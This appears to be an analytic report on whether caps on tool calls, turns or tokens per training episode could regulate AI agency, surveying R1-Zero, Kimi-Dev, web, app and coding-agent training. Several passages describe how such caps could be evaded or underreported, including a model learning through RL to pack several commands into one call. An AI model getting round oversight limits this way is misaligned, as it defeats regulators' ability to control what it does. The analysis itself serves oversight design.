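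Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to cap agency itself. They divide it into how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Small classifiers called probes would measure these properties from the model's internal activity, and the same technique could raise or lower them. Measuring agency this way would avoid disputes over what counts as one action, and might catch a persistent agent that makes few API calls. Any developer can already count API calls, however, while Boddy and Joseph only hypothesise that the probes would work.

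### The same cap on training rollouts

Training rollouts normally run without human intervention, so all the counted actions in an episode are consecutive. The closest equivalent of Osogami's limit is therefore a maximum number of tool calls per episode. Assuming one call per turn, a maximum of 50 would rule out the software-repair training in Zhang's survey, which takes about 64 turns, but would still allow a long answer without tools.

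Osogami's safety argument applies only partly to training, because it concerns the effects an agent's actions have on the world while it is acting. If a developer trains a model with live internet access, the rollouts are autonomous action sequences in his sense, and his limit on operation arguably already covers them. If the tools are simulations inside a sealed computer, the calls affect nothing outside it and might not count as actions.

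The larger worry about sealed training is how the finished model will behave, and thousands of uneventful rollouts are weak evidence about that. To extend the induction to training, a regulator would have to observe models trained with at most T−1 calls, then allow T if they behaved well in use. But those models would also differ in size, data and compute, so it would be hard to tell whether the cap had made them safe.

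A cap on rollouts, like BoMAI's sealed room, would not restrict use after training. A developer could train with at most 50 calls per episode and then sell an agent that makes 5,000. The cap also would not cover supervised fine-tuning on recordings of long agent runs, because the model generates no rollouts during such training.

Osogami describes a related way around limits on computation during use. An agent finds a good sequence of steps by searching, then fine-tunes its language model to perform the whole sequence in one step. Under a cap on tool calls, a developer could similarly teach a model to write one program in place of 40 separate calls. RL might also produce this habit without anyone intending it. If episodes end after 10 calls, a model that packs five commands into each call can finish tasks that would otherwise run out of calls, so it earns more reward and training reinforces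 the packing. The developer would still truthfully report 10 calls per episode, although the model ran 50 commands.

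## Reasoning models trained on one long answer without tools

Some training has a tool-call count of zero. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, two models that had learned to solve hard problems by writing a single long answer without using tools. The company published its method, which later appeared in *Nature*, in enough detail to work out what a declaration about the training would have contained.

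### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the simpler case because it went straight from pre-training to RL. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) left out supervised fine-tuning, believing that human examples of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The questions covered mathematics, coding and logic, and a program could check every answer. A mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, a compiler ran the model's program against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to answers that put the reasoning and the final answer inside the right markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

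Although the compiler is outside software, it was part of the grader and the model never read its output, so running it would not count as a tool call.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compared each answer's reward with the group's average. DeepSeek's version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. Ignoring the format reward, the result, called the advantage, is almost 4 for a single right answer among 16 and about 1 for each right answer when half the group is right. Each update used 32 questions, or 512 answers, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates.

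The reward did not favour length, but the average answer grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as the model learned to check its own work and try alternatives. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and to 65,536 after that. Average length and accuracy both jumped when the limit doubled. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a selective school competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

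The choice of algorithm allowed this growth. PPO usually applies a small penalty on every token for departing from a reference model, which DeepSeek notes may discourage long answers. GRPO applies the penalty at a different point in the calculation. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 updates, so that R1-Zero could change substantially over training.

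DeepSeek also compared the two algorithms on a smaller model and found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the usual setting, but nearly as well at λ = 1, where the final result counts in full for every token. PPO's second network has trouble predicting the outcome from part of a long answer, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. Using the final result directly therefore seems to have worked better than relying on those predictions.

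DeepSeek trained R1, its model for users, in more stages. Training started with several thousand worked examples, and the final round of RL added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 reached 79.8% on the same AIME test. Both rounds of RL still scored single answers written without tools.

### What a declaration would have contained

A report on R1-Zero's training would list one turn, no tool calls, episodes of up to 65,536 tokens and one reward after the last token. The longest answers had a reward delay of 65,535 tokens (zero turns) and a credit-assignment horizon of 65,536 tokens (one turn). Such an episode is slightly longer than the invented long answer in the first section but otherwise the same. Of the invented limits in that section, only those counted in tokens would forbid it.

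If DeepSeek had been required to report its token limit, it would have declared 32,768 tokens before training and amended the figure when it raised the limit after 8,200 updates, just as the model improved abruptly. A regulator that had to approve any increase would at least have been alerted at that point. However, the limit is a poor guide to the length of a normal answer. Zhang puts R1's average on the 2025 AIME at about 23,000 tokens, which is 70% of the 32,768-token limit in R1's first RL stage, and R1 writes much less on easy questions.

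Regulators who permit AI tools would probably want to allow a model like R1, which answers the question it receives and stops. DeepSeek lists R1's inability to use search engines or calculators among its limitations. But a limit on tokens would restrict R1 before it restricted some agents, as Zhang's comparison of typical episode lengths shows.

| Task | Turns | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
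| School arithmetic | 1 | 200–800 |
| Harder school mathematics | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on realistic websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

No single token limit separates all one-turn training from all agent training. A limit of 10,000 tokens would forbid training on competition mathematics but allow the shorter shopping tasks, in which an agent takes several actions. A limit of 50,000 would allow most competition mathematics, all the shopping tasks and some website tasks, but it would still exclude R1-Zero, whose developer allowed for longer answers.

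### What an environment adds

Zhang traces the difference between training with and without tools to the environment. When a model writes an answer without tools, its next state is just the text so far plus the token it has chosen, so the training software can go back to any point in the text and let the model continue differently. After a tool call, the next state also depends on something outside the model. A website may have changed since the last visit, or a request may time out.

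An agent usually sees only part of that outside world. It sees the results of a database query but not the database, and a file only when it opens it. A call that turns out badly may have been the best choice given what the agent knew, or a sensible way to find out more. Zhang notes that most methods assign credit based on outcomes and do not separate these cases from mistakes.

In an extreme case, a log may not contain enough information to tell whether an action was good or bad. Suppose a hidden switch is up half the time, and an agent happens to press button A whenever it is up and button B whenever it is down. Every attempt succeeds, and the log records the buttons and the successes but not the switch. If B would have failed when the switch was up, while either button would have worked when it was down, then A is better on average. In the reverse case, B is better. Both cases produce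 the same log, and Zhang proves that no method using only the text, actions and rewards can tell them apart.

Inspectors who want to check a declaration by rerunning part of a training run like R1-Zero's mainly need the model, the questions and the random seeds. Even then, the rerun may not match the original exactly, because feeding saved text back into a model does not exactly restore its internal state. Zhang recommends measuring the resulting noise. For an agent, inspectors would also have to restore every website, file and program as it was at the time.

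Zhang describes these as tendencies with exceptions, but R1-Zero is a clear case because its training included no environment that could respond to the model's actions. A rule that ignores such training misses little if the resulting skill applies only to mathematics and puzzles, but if the skill carries over to agents, a developer could do much of the work of building an agent in runs that report zero tool calls.

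### Whether tool-free training makes better agents

The most detailed evidence comes from software repair. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from GitHub projects, and for each one a model must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The model can work as an agent that explores the code, runs tests and decides when to finish. Engineers can also split the job into a fixed series of single-turn questions, such as which file contains the bug and what the corrected code should be, an approach known as Agentless. R1 scored 49.2% with this kind of pipeline, so the score is only weak evidence of how well it would work as an agent.

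In *Kimi-Dev*, a project led by Moonshot AI, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training for the pipeline would help an agent. They continued pre-training an open 72-billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, mostly about software. They then fine-tuned it on reasoning written by R1 and applied RL to single-turn code editing. The RL limit was 64,000 tokens, almost the same as R1-Zero's, but it also had to cover a prompt containing whole files. For bug fixes, the reward was 1 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise.

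Up to this point the RL had involved no tool calls. The team then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recordings of a Claude model working as an agent. The resulting agent, allowed up to 100 turns per task, fixed 48.6% of the bugs on its first attempt, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49.0%. That was a modest score even in 2025, when GPT-5 reached 74.9% in OpenAI's own set-up, but the team reached it without any RL on agent tasks.

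They also applied the same agent fine-tuning to copies of the model saved after each training stage, varying the number of recorded agent runs. The copy that had been through RL did best in nearly every comparison. With roughly 100 runs (about 8 million tokens), it matched the original model's best score, which had required all 5,016 runs and about 48 times as many tokens. After fine-tuning on all the runs, it kept solving more tasks when allowed over 70 turns, even though its RL had covered only one turn. The original model gained little after about 50 turns.

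These results exaggerate the effect of the RL. More than half of the 150 billion tokens in the continued pre-training came from synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents at work, repeated four times, so the model had already trained on examples of agents before RL. The copy saved after the continued pre-training also caught up with the RL copy once both had been fine-tuned on 200 recordings. The fairest comparison is with the copy saved just before RL, which performed much like the RL copy at most sizes of fine-tuning set. With no agent fine-tuning, the RL copy did worse, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the pipeline's question format. Most of the advantage over the original model may therefore come from the software material and the reasoning examples.

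Single-turn RL can make a model worse at changing a wrong answer when told to try again, a skill that agents need. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with single-turn RL and then gave it five attempts at each mathematics problem, telling it only to try again after a wrong answer. In about 70% of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Published models showed a similar effect, with the proportion of distinct answers falling from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with one variant of GRPO, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with another.

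Liu and colleagues explain this by the way RL concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, the chance that two independent attempts match is

Σ q(y)².

A model that divides its probability 50%, 30% and 20% among three answers repeats its previous answer 38% of the time. If RL moves it to 90% and 10% on two answers, it does so 82% of the time. The calculation assumes that the model ignores the feedback, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues observed. When they trained on several attempts per problem instead, accuracy over several turns improved by up to 14%. But *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared the two kinds of training on school arithmetic and found little benefit from multi-turn training. Neither result settles how such models would behave with real tools, because a request to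 try again gives the model almost no information, whereas a failed software test shows what went wrong.

Training on mathematics alone seems to carry over to agents only weakly. *M2A* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models specialised in mathematics often gain little at coding or agent planning, that RL on several kinds of task at once does not reliably improve agents, and that training in reasoning and in tool use can interfere with each other. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains from RL passed between mathematics and code, where the patterns of reasoning are similar, but not to questions that depend on knowledge. However, TARL, a method in Zhang's survey, mixed mathematics problems into the training of tool-using agents and improved their success rate by over 6%. It also used a language model to score every turn, so the mathematics may not explain the improvement.

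RL on tool-free answers therefore does not seem to turn a language model into an agent by itself. At least in software, though, it can help produce a model that needs very little further training to become one. A tool-call threshold would also miss that final stage if, as here, it is fine-tuning on recordings. A declaration about episodes would not include the 100 recorded runs that brought the RL copy of Kimi-Dev up to the original model's best score. *M2A* proposes another route, merging the weight changes from mathematics training into a separately trained agent. Someone other than the original developer can also carry out the final stage. DeepSeek released R1's weights to the public, and Moonshot used R1's answers as training material.

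### Possible repairs

A regulator could count only the steps that depend on a response from outside the model. This fits Zhang's account of what makes agents different, and an experiment in *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lends it some support. When a 12-billion-parameter model attempted 62 tasks on realistic websites, prompting it to reconsider and continue whenever it declared itself finished raised its success rate from 23% to at least 28%. Spending similar computation on longer thinking before each action, or on choosing among several candidate actions, gained less than 3%. *Thinking vs. Doing* explains that another action can bring in new information, while further thought only rearranges what the model already has. The difference is only a few tasks out of 62, and some prior thought clearly helped, since the model succeeded on about 15% of the tasks without reasoning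 first and 24% with it. But the experiment suggests that counting outside responses captures something that token counts miss.

Counting outside responses is a problem because they differ so much in what they contribute. Liu and colleagues trained some models on up to 10 attempts at a mathematics problem, so up to nine steps would depend on an outside request to try again. That is as many as in a short shopping task, although nobody would call the model an agent. A mathematics assistant that uses a calculator 20 times would likewise have 20 outside responses, all of which it could have worked out itself. The regulator could exempt programs that always return the same output for the same input. This would exclude calculators, but also a sealed test computer that resets before each episode, where a model can practise long sequences of commands. The exemption would also leave R1-Zero's count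 at zero.

Limiting the number of tokens per turn would constrain R1-Zero but works badly against agents. The software-repair agents in Zhang's survey used only about 2,000 tokens in each of their 64 or so turns, so a limit of 10,000 tokens per turn would allow them while stopping a model that solves one competition problem. A developer could also evade the limit by interrupting a 60,000-token answer five times with an automatic message to continue, then reporting six turns of 10,000. Preventing this requires a limit on turns too, and even 10 turns of 10,000 tokens would allow longer answers than any R1-Zero could write. A regulator might still want a limit per turn because people find it hard to oversee one very long step, but R1-Zero's jump in accuracy when its limit doubled suggests that such a limit would reduce performance.

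The regulator could instead keep the token limit and exempt subjects in which a program can check the answer. This would preserve mathematics tools, but it would also exempt the training in which capability can grow fastest, because checkable answers make this kind of training effective. DeepSeek expects RL eventually to solve any task that a program can evaluate, however hard people find it, and calls tasks without reliable checks an open problem. The exemption would also extend well beyond mathematics, since unit tests can check software. DeepSeek's RL data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, each with its own tests, and the entire RL stage of Kimi-Dev would qualify. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its data because it could not easily verify them, so under the exemption a developer could train a model to repair software but not to write proofs.

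Exempting only mathematics would avoid these results, but someone would have to decide which problems count as mathematics. Many programming puzzles are mathematics problems with a program as the answer, and the logic data that DeepSeek used included questions adapted from programming contests. Even if everyone agreed on the boundary, training only on exempt problems would also improve a model's ability to write software if *Breaking Barriers* is right that gains transfer between mathematics and code.

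## Web, search and terminal agents trained under different turn limits

A threshold on tool calls makes sense only if the number of calls in training changes what the trained model can do. The R1 models provide little evidence on this because they made no tool calls in training. Several groups have tested it by training copies of one model under different turn limits. They mostly used small open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

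### Web agents allowed 5, 10 or 20 actions

Shen and colleagues, who prompted web agents to keep going after they declared themselves finished, also trained web agents. They used WebArena, a set of working website replicas that includes a shop, a Reddit forum, the code-hosting service GitLab, a content management system and a map. The agent could click, type, scroll, go back, search, or stop with an answer. It took one action per turn, so a limit on turns was roughly a limit on tool calls.

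The agents trained on 750 tasks with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 actions per episode. Every agent was then tested on 62 other tasks with a limit of 30 actions. A typical task needs about six.

The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, filtered behaviour cloning, discards failed rollouts and makes every action in the successful ones more likely. A rollout that reaches the turn limit before completing the task counts as a failure, so the model learns only from successes within the limit.

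With a limit of 5 actions, the agent learned quickly and then got worse as training continued. Few rollouts succeeded within the limit, and those that did were short, so the agent had little to learn from. In the tests it often stopped too early, although it was allowed 30 actions.

With a limit of 20, learning was much slower. A successful rollout of 20 actions may contain a dozen that contributed nothing, and the algorithm reinforces those as strongly as the useful ones. The researchers read the rollouts and found that the agent at first learned to favour going back and trying random links, and recovered only after several rounds of training. Agents trained with longer limits did better on the CMS, where tasks require exploration, but the limit made little difference on Reddit.

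Shen and colleagues then tried raising the limit during training. When they multiplied the starting limit of 10 actions by the round number, up to a maximum of 30, the success rate after ten rounds was 32.25%, nearly 3 points better than with a fixed limit of 20. When they added one action per round, it was 29.50%. By their formula, the slower schedule would have reached only 20 actions by the tenth round, so the two schedules differ in maximum episode length as well as in how fast the limit rose.

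They repeated the comparison with about 11,000 generated training tasks and tested on all 812 WebArena tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Limit in training | Average | Shop | CMS | Reddit | GitLab | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.3 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 30.9 | 5.5 | 27.7 |
| 10 actions | 23.8 | 28.4 | 15.6 | 26.0 | 13.2 | 34.7 |
| 30 actions | 19.0 | 25.7 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 8.7 | 28.6 |
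| 10, rising to 30 | 26.1 | 33.9 | 15.5 | 35.3 | 15.7 | 40.5 |

Training with a fixed limit of 30 actions was hardly better than no training. On the CMS, where longer limits had helped in the small experiment, a limit of 10 clearly beat 30. On WebVoyager, a test with 427 tasks on 13 real websites, the agent trained with a fixed limit of 30 succeeded in 45.2% of tasks, compared with 55.8% for the untrained model, 59.1% for a fixed limit of 10 and 64.8% for the rising limit.

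The best and worst of these trained agents are almost 20 points apart on WebVoyager, but a developer would report a maximum of 30 turns for both. A declaration would need to include the schedule to be informative.

### Where more turns stop helping

The turn limit at which an agent stops improving depends on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026), a project involving Alibaba's Qwen group, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO under fixed limits from 10 to 80 interactions. On AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify, success rose from about 17% at a limit of 10 to about 60% at 30. It stayed in that range up to a limit of 60, while the resources needed for training kept growing. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of multi-turn requests to other software, success plateaued at limits from 20 to 50.

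A training limit of 50 falls within the BFCL plateau, but in a separate comparison the model trained at 50 was unstable and averaged 60.4%, compared with 66.9% at a limit of 15. Zhang and colleagues also say that both benchmarks stop any attempt at 50 interactions, so it is unclear how well they measure what an agent trained with a limit of 60 or 80 can do.

Their main proposal is to let the agent's own results set the limit. The software records the lengths of the last 100 successful rollouts and finds the length that 90% of them did not exceed, P₉₀. It adds 10 for exploration and moves the current limit K a tenth of the way towards the total:

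K_new = 0.9 K + 0.1 (P₉₀ + 10)

If the limit is 15 and nine in ten successes took at most 12 interactions, the next limit is 15.7. If the limit is 50 and P₉₀ is 25, it falls to 48.5. Whether it started at 10 or 50, the limit settled inside the plateau. The resulting agent averaged 39.5% on AppWorld, against 31.1% for a fixed limit of 50 and 21.5% for 15. (These averages are lower than the figures from the first experiment, which used a more generous score based on the best of eight attempts.)

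The formula settles at K = P₉₀ + 10, so the resulting "frontier" includes an allowance that the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that the final value depends on such settings. A bigger problem for a regulator is that nobody knows the limit before the run, and the limits reported afterwards would partly reflect how competent the agent had become.

A similar levelling-off appears without RL. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate recordings of a stronger model working at the command line. They cut each recording off at a token limit, varied only that limit, and gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

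| Tokens kept per recording | 4,096 | 8,192 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least 6 of 8 attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

The models' reliability rose with the length of the recordings they were trained on and levelled off at about 12,000 tokens. Models trained on the shortest recordings tended to give up early. This may be because a cut recording shows an ending only if the whole task was short, though Dang and colleagues do not test this. At 16,384 tokens, the models tended to carry on unnecessarily, and their successful attempts averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction, up from 10.8 at 12,288 tokens.

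The plateau depended partly on the choice of material. When the team first trained on short extracts and then added only the longer continuations to which the partly trained model assigned high probability, successful attempts at 16,384 tokens rose from 110 to 126. With half of the long material, the figure was 122. If a regulator set a cap at today's plateau, on the assumption that nobody needs more, a better training method could later make the cap restrictive.

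### The limits in use

The web and app agents in these experiments mostly trained under limits of 10 to 50 interactions. Shen and colleagues (2025) set the limit at 30. ScalingInter-RL, also from 2025, raises the limit steadily during training. Its developers reported that training with a large budget from the start "quickly collapses". Zhang and colleagues ran the method for comparison, raising the limit from 10 to 50. Software-repair agents can average about 64 turns per episode.

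Some developers set limits in hours. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for tasks that involve long-running experiments and would overflow the model's context window unless the harness managed the context. The agent's RL training stages allowed 2, then 4, then 6 hours per attempt. Such a developer can report a time limit but may not have a tool-call limit. One call that starts an hour-long experiment uses a sixth of the 6-hour limit, while hundreds of quick file searches may use less.

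These systems do different work, so the figures do not give a growth rate, but they do suggest that a single number would quickly go out of date. The best web agent in Shen and colleagues' 2025 experiments had a limit of 30, which is only the start of the plateau on AppWorld. Very large budgets do not always help. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent stopped improving at a budget of 100 calls and failed to make use of more, though that experiment varied the budget only during use, not in training.

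### Whether training at one length gives ability at another

Suppose a developer trains an agent with at most 10 tool calls per episode. If the finished model performs well only on tasks that take about 10 calls or fewer, the training cap directly limits what people can do with it. If the model still performs well on tasks that take 50 or 500 calls, the cap mainly affects how the developer trains.

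One reason to expect skill to carry over is that many long tasks repeat the same kind of decision. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical paper, considers agents that must reach a goal. If an agent heading for a distant goal takes the same actions as it would when heading for a waypoint on the route, then once it has learned to reach nearby goals, it should also reach goals at any distance. The paper contains a proof that this is possible under some assumptions. A language model working in an office may not resemble such an agent, since its waypoints are seldom so clearly laid out.

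In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues at Microsoft and Yonsei University (2026) built tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions they required. Increasing the number of actions alone destabilised training. Longer tasks give the agent more chances to make a mistake and make it harder to tell which action caused a failure. Reducing the number of decisions per episode made training more stable and produced better agents, which also coped better with longer versions of the task.

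The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* mentions experiments with Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. It describes shortening the episode by having the agent bundle several actions into one or having the developer divide the goal into subgoals. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a commercial summary of the research, a model trained on Sudoku grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve grids with 45, but the skill did not extend to puzzles requiring a solving technique the model had not met. If that is right, training on short tasks taught the model to apply known rules for longer, which is a narrower ability than planning.

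The bundling result weakens the case for a cap on tool calls. Kim and colleagues recommend bundling as good engineering, though it closely resembles the possible evasion described in an earlier section, in which a model under a cap learns to pack several commands into one call. A developer whose model fills three Sudoku cells per turn can train on a 30-cell grid in 10 turns and declare 10, and the resulting agent may be more capable than one trained to fill one cell per turn.

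Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built long tasks by chaining school arithmetic questions so that the answer to each question supplied a number in the next. The 3-billion-parameter model received the whole chain in one prompt, worked without tools, and earned a reward only for the final answer. It trained first on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five.

Before training, the model answered 82.79% of single questions correctly. If errors were independent, it should have managed two in a row 68.54% of the time, but it managed 35.06%. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap with a second factor. Let p be the chance of answering one question correctly and σⱼ the chance of handling the extra demands of step j, such as carrying earlier results forward. The probability that everything is still right after step j is then

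sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁, with s₀ = 1.

With p = 0.9 and σ = 1 at every step, a chain of five succeeds 59% of the time. With σ = 0.8 it succeeds 19% of the time, even though each question is as easy as before.

Accuracy on chains of two questions rose to only 39.42% after RL on single questions, but to 56.22% after training that included chains of two. Training only on chains of five did not help, because the model so rarely reached a correct final answer that it had little to learn from.

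However, some of the improvement carried over to chains longer than those used in training. A model trained on chains of up to three answered 15.55% of chains of four correctly, compared with 6.70% before training and 18.77% after the full course. On chains of five, accuracy was 3.57% before training, 9.23% after training on chains of up to four, and 9.82% after the full course. At both lengths, most of the gain came before the model practised on chains of that length. The training also improved scores on harder mathematics tests by a factor of up to 2.06. *R-Horizon* (2025) likewise links existing problems into longer ones for RL.

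A declaration would list all of this training as one turn with no tool calls. The training varied length by changing the number of dependent problems in the prompt, which the four quantities reflect only indirectly, through longer answers.

The clearest contrary result comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on workflows of four tool calls. It completed all 20 test workflows of that length, but only 5 of 20 with eight calls and none of 20 with sixteen. Another copy trained on sixteen-call workflows completed 17 of 20, so a model of that size can learn workflows of that length. However, the researchers tested transfer with only one trained copy of this very small model, and they tested their larger models only at the lengths used in training.

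The failures also have different causes. Shen and colleagues' web agent, trained with a limit of 5, had apparently learned to stop early, which a harness can partly correct by telling the model to continue. Losing track of an intermediate result is harder to correct with a harness. The results on arithmetic chains suggest that a model needs some practice keeping track, though not necessarily at full length. The ability to apply a familiar rule repeatedly seems to carry over best to longer tasks. A limit of h calls in training is therefore a poor predictor of the longest task the trained model can do.

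The starting model and the harness, the software around the model, also matter. The 12-billion-parameter model completed over half of the WebVoyager tasks before Shen and colleagues trained it with RL. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks, note that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with a better harness. For example, a harness that summarises earlier work can fit a long task into a short context.

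### What limits of 10 and 50 calls would have done

The table applies two possible caps to these training runs, counting each interaction as one call.

| Training | Calls per episode | Cap of 10 | Cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained arithmetic | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Terminal agents imitating recordings | No RL episodes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Web agents, fixed low limit | At most 5 or 10 | Allowed | Allowed |
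| Web agent, rising limit | At most 30 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| App agent, ScalingInter-RL | At most 50 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| App agents, high fixed limit | At most 60 or 80 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software repair | About 64 on average | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| *KLong* | At most 6 hours | Unclear | Unclear |

A cap of 10 turns would have reduced performance much more on some benchmarks than on others. On WebVoyager it would have lowered the best result from 64.8% to 59.1%, which a company might accept. On AppWorld it would have removed most of the 7-billion-parameter model's ability, since that model reached about 17% at a limit of 10 and 60% at 30. A cap of 50 would have had almost no effect on either benchmark, because the best agents trained within it. That cap would have ruled out the software-repair training, which is probably closer to what worries people about autonomous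 agents, but a developer could still have taught the same work from recordings.

A cap would also affect weak and strong agents differently. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of actions an agent takes from the minimum the task requires, which is eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A cap of 50 would stop an agent that fails that often from finishing the task, while a reliable agent could finish with 30 operations to spare. The same cap therefore leaves room for harder tasks as models become more reliable.

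The same number of steps also means different things in different kinds of work. Wang and colleagues found that agents controlling robots can fail completely at three steps in sequence, while web agents can still handle that many. The number of steps also doesn't measure their consequences. The main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent, and both would fit under a cap of 10.

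## Counting episodes, turns and tool calls in long coding-agent runs

A cap of 10 or 50 calls per episode works only if two people counting the same episode get the same number. They would agree for a web agent that clicks once per turn. Calls are harder to count in long programming tasks, because the harness rewrites the model's history, starts helper agents and retries failed work, while the training software monitors the run from outside the harness.

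*QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Alibaba uses for RL on such tasks. In one kind of task, the model builds a whole software repository from a written specification. Rollouts with a 122-billion-parameter model averaged 1.93 hours. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen 3.8 2.4T, improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on NL2RepoBench, a test of this kind of work, after 48 updates.

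The agents worked inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which is closed software. QwenGyre leaves this harness unchanged and uses a relay program to pass each of the harness's requests to the model in training and save a copy of the request and the response. Wang and colleagues argue that rebuilding a harness inside the training software would be impractical because the most capable ones are closed and change quickly. They also argue that a model trained in a rebuilt harness would work in a different one after release.

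Using an outside harness changes what a developer can count. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in older set-ups the training software ran the agent itself, and each rollout produced one continuous text. With an outside harness, the training software receives only a series of requests and responses, and the developer has to decide how to assemble them.

### How one task becomes several trajectories

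QwenGyre assembles model calls into trajectories, which are chains where each request contains all of the previous request and response, plus something new. Compaction breaks the chain because the next request contains a summary instead of the history. A sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of the job, begins a new chain because it has its own instructions and history.

Wang and colleagues published the record of one rollout, in which the agent had to build a Python analytics toolkit of nine packages. The relay logged 636 requests, which formed ten trajectories. Three came from the main agent and covered its work before compaction, the writing of the summary, and its work afterwards. The other seven came from five sub-agent runs, one of which also compacted its history. No trajectory contains the whole rollout. Joining them into one text would make the model appear to have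 read things that were not in its context when it wrote a given response.

Rollouts can split into pieces even without helpers. He et al. trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair code with mini-SWE-agent, an openly available harness. Only 36% of rollouts stayed in one piece, and the average was 2.4 pieces. One cause is that the same text can be tokenized in more than one way. The model may write "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but when the harness sends the text back, the software may divide it into "hav" and "ing". The tokens no longer match, so the software closes one piece and starts another.

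If a developer counted each piece of a rollout as an episode, the reported episode lengths would depend partly on how words divide into tokens. For rollouts averaging 48 tool calls and 2.4 pieces, the developer would report an average of 20 tool calls per episode.

### How one reward reaches all of them

When a QwenGyre rollout ends, an evaluator scores the files it leaves behind. For the repository tasks, the evaluator was another Alibaba model using independently written tests. The model attempts each task 16 times, and an algorithm related to GRPO computes each rollout's advantage. The software then selects up to five trajectories from each rollout, starting with the main agent's work, then its summaries, then the sub-agents' work, then their summaries. Every selected trajectory receives the advantage of the whole rollout.

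Training therefore discourages good work by a sub-agent when the rollout as a whole scores poorly. The reward also applies to responses from before compaction. A response from the first few minutes gets credit for a score that arrives hours later, even though the main agent's final responses were based only on a summary of that early work. The credit-assignment horizon is the whole rollout, however many times the harness has summarised it.

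In the published rollout, a limit of five trajectories would include the main agent's three and two of the sub-agents' six working ones, if all of them contained text to train on. Training on one trajectory per rollout gave lower scores, while training on five did about as well as training on all of them and cut the computing time for updates by a quarter. A developer could also use this selection to report less, by declaring only the trajectories it trained on, although the sub-agents it left out also affected the score.

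How a developer divides a rollout affects training. He and colleagues give the example of two attempts at one task, a success that is split into three pieces and a failure that stays whole. The average reward per rollout is 1/2, so the success has an advantage of +1/2 and the failure −1/2. The average reward per piece is 3/4, so each piece of the success has an advantage of +1/4 and the failure −3/4. Of four other training frameworks they examined, two average by rollout and two by piece.

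He and colleagues tested this on their repair agent. Averaging the reward by piece gave a best validation score of 35.0%. Averaging it by rollout lowered the score to 33.1%, but also giving each rollout equal weight in the update raised it to 38.2%. This is one comparison on one small model, but Wang and colleagues also weight by rollout, so developers have their own reasons to keep a rollout's pieces together in their records. In He and colleagues' system, a single identifier links a rollout's model requests, rewards and logs, and an inspector could use it to count.

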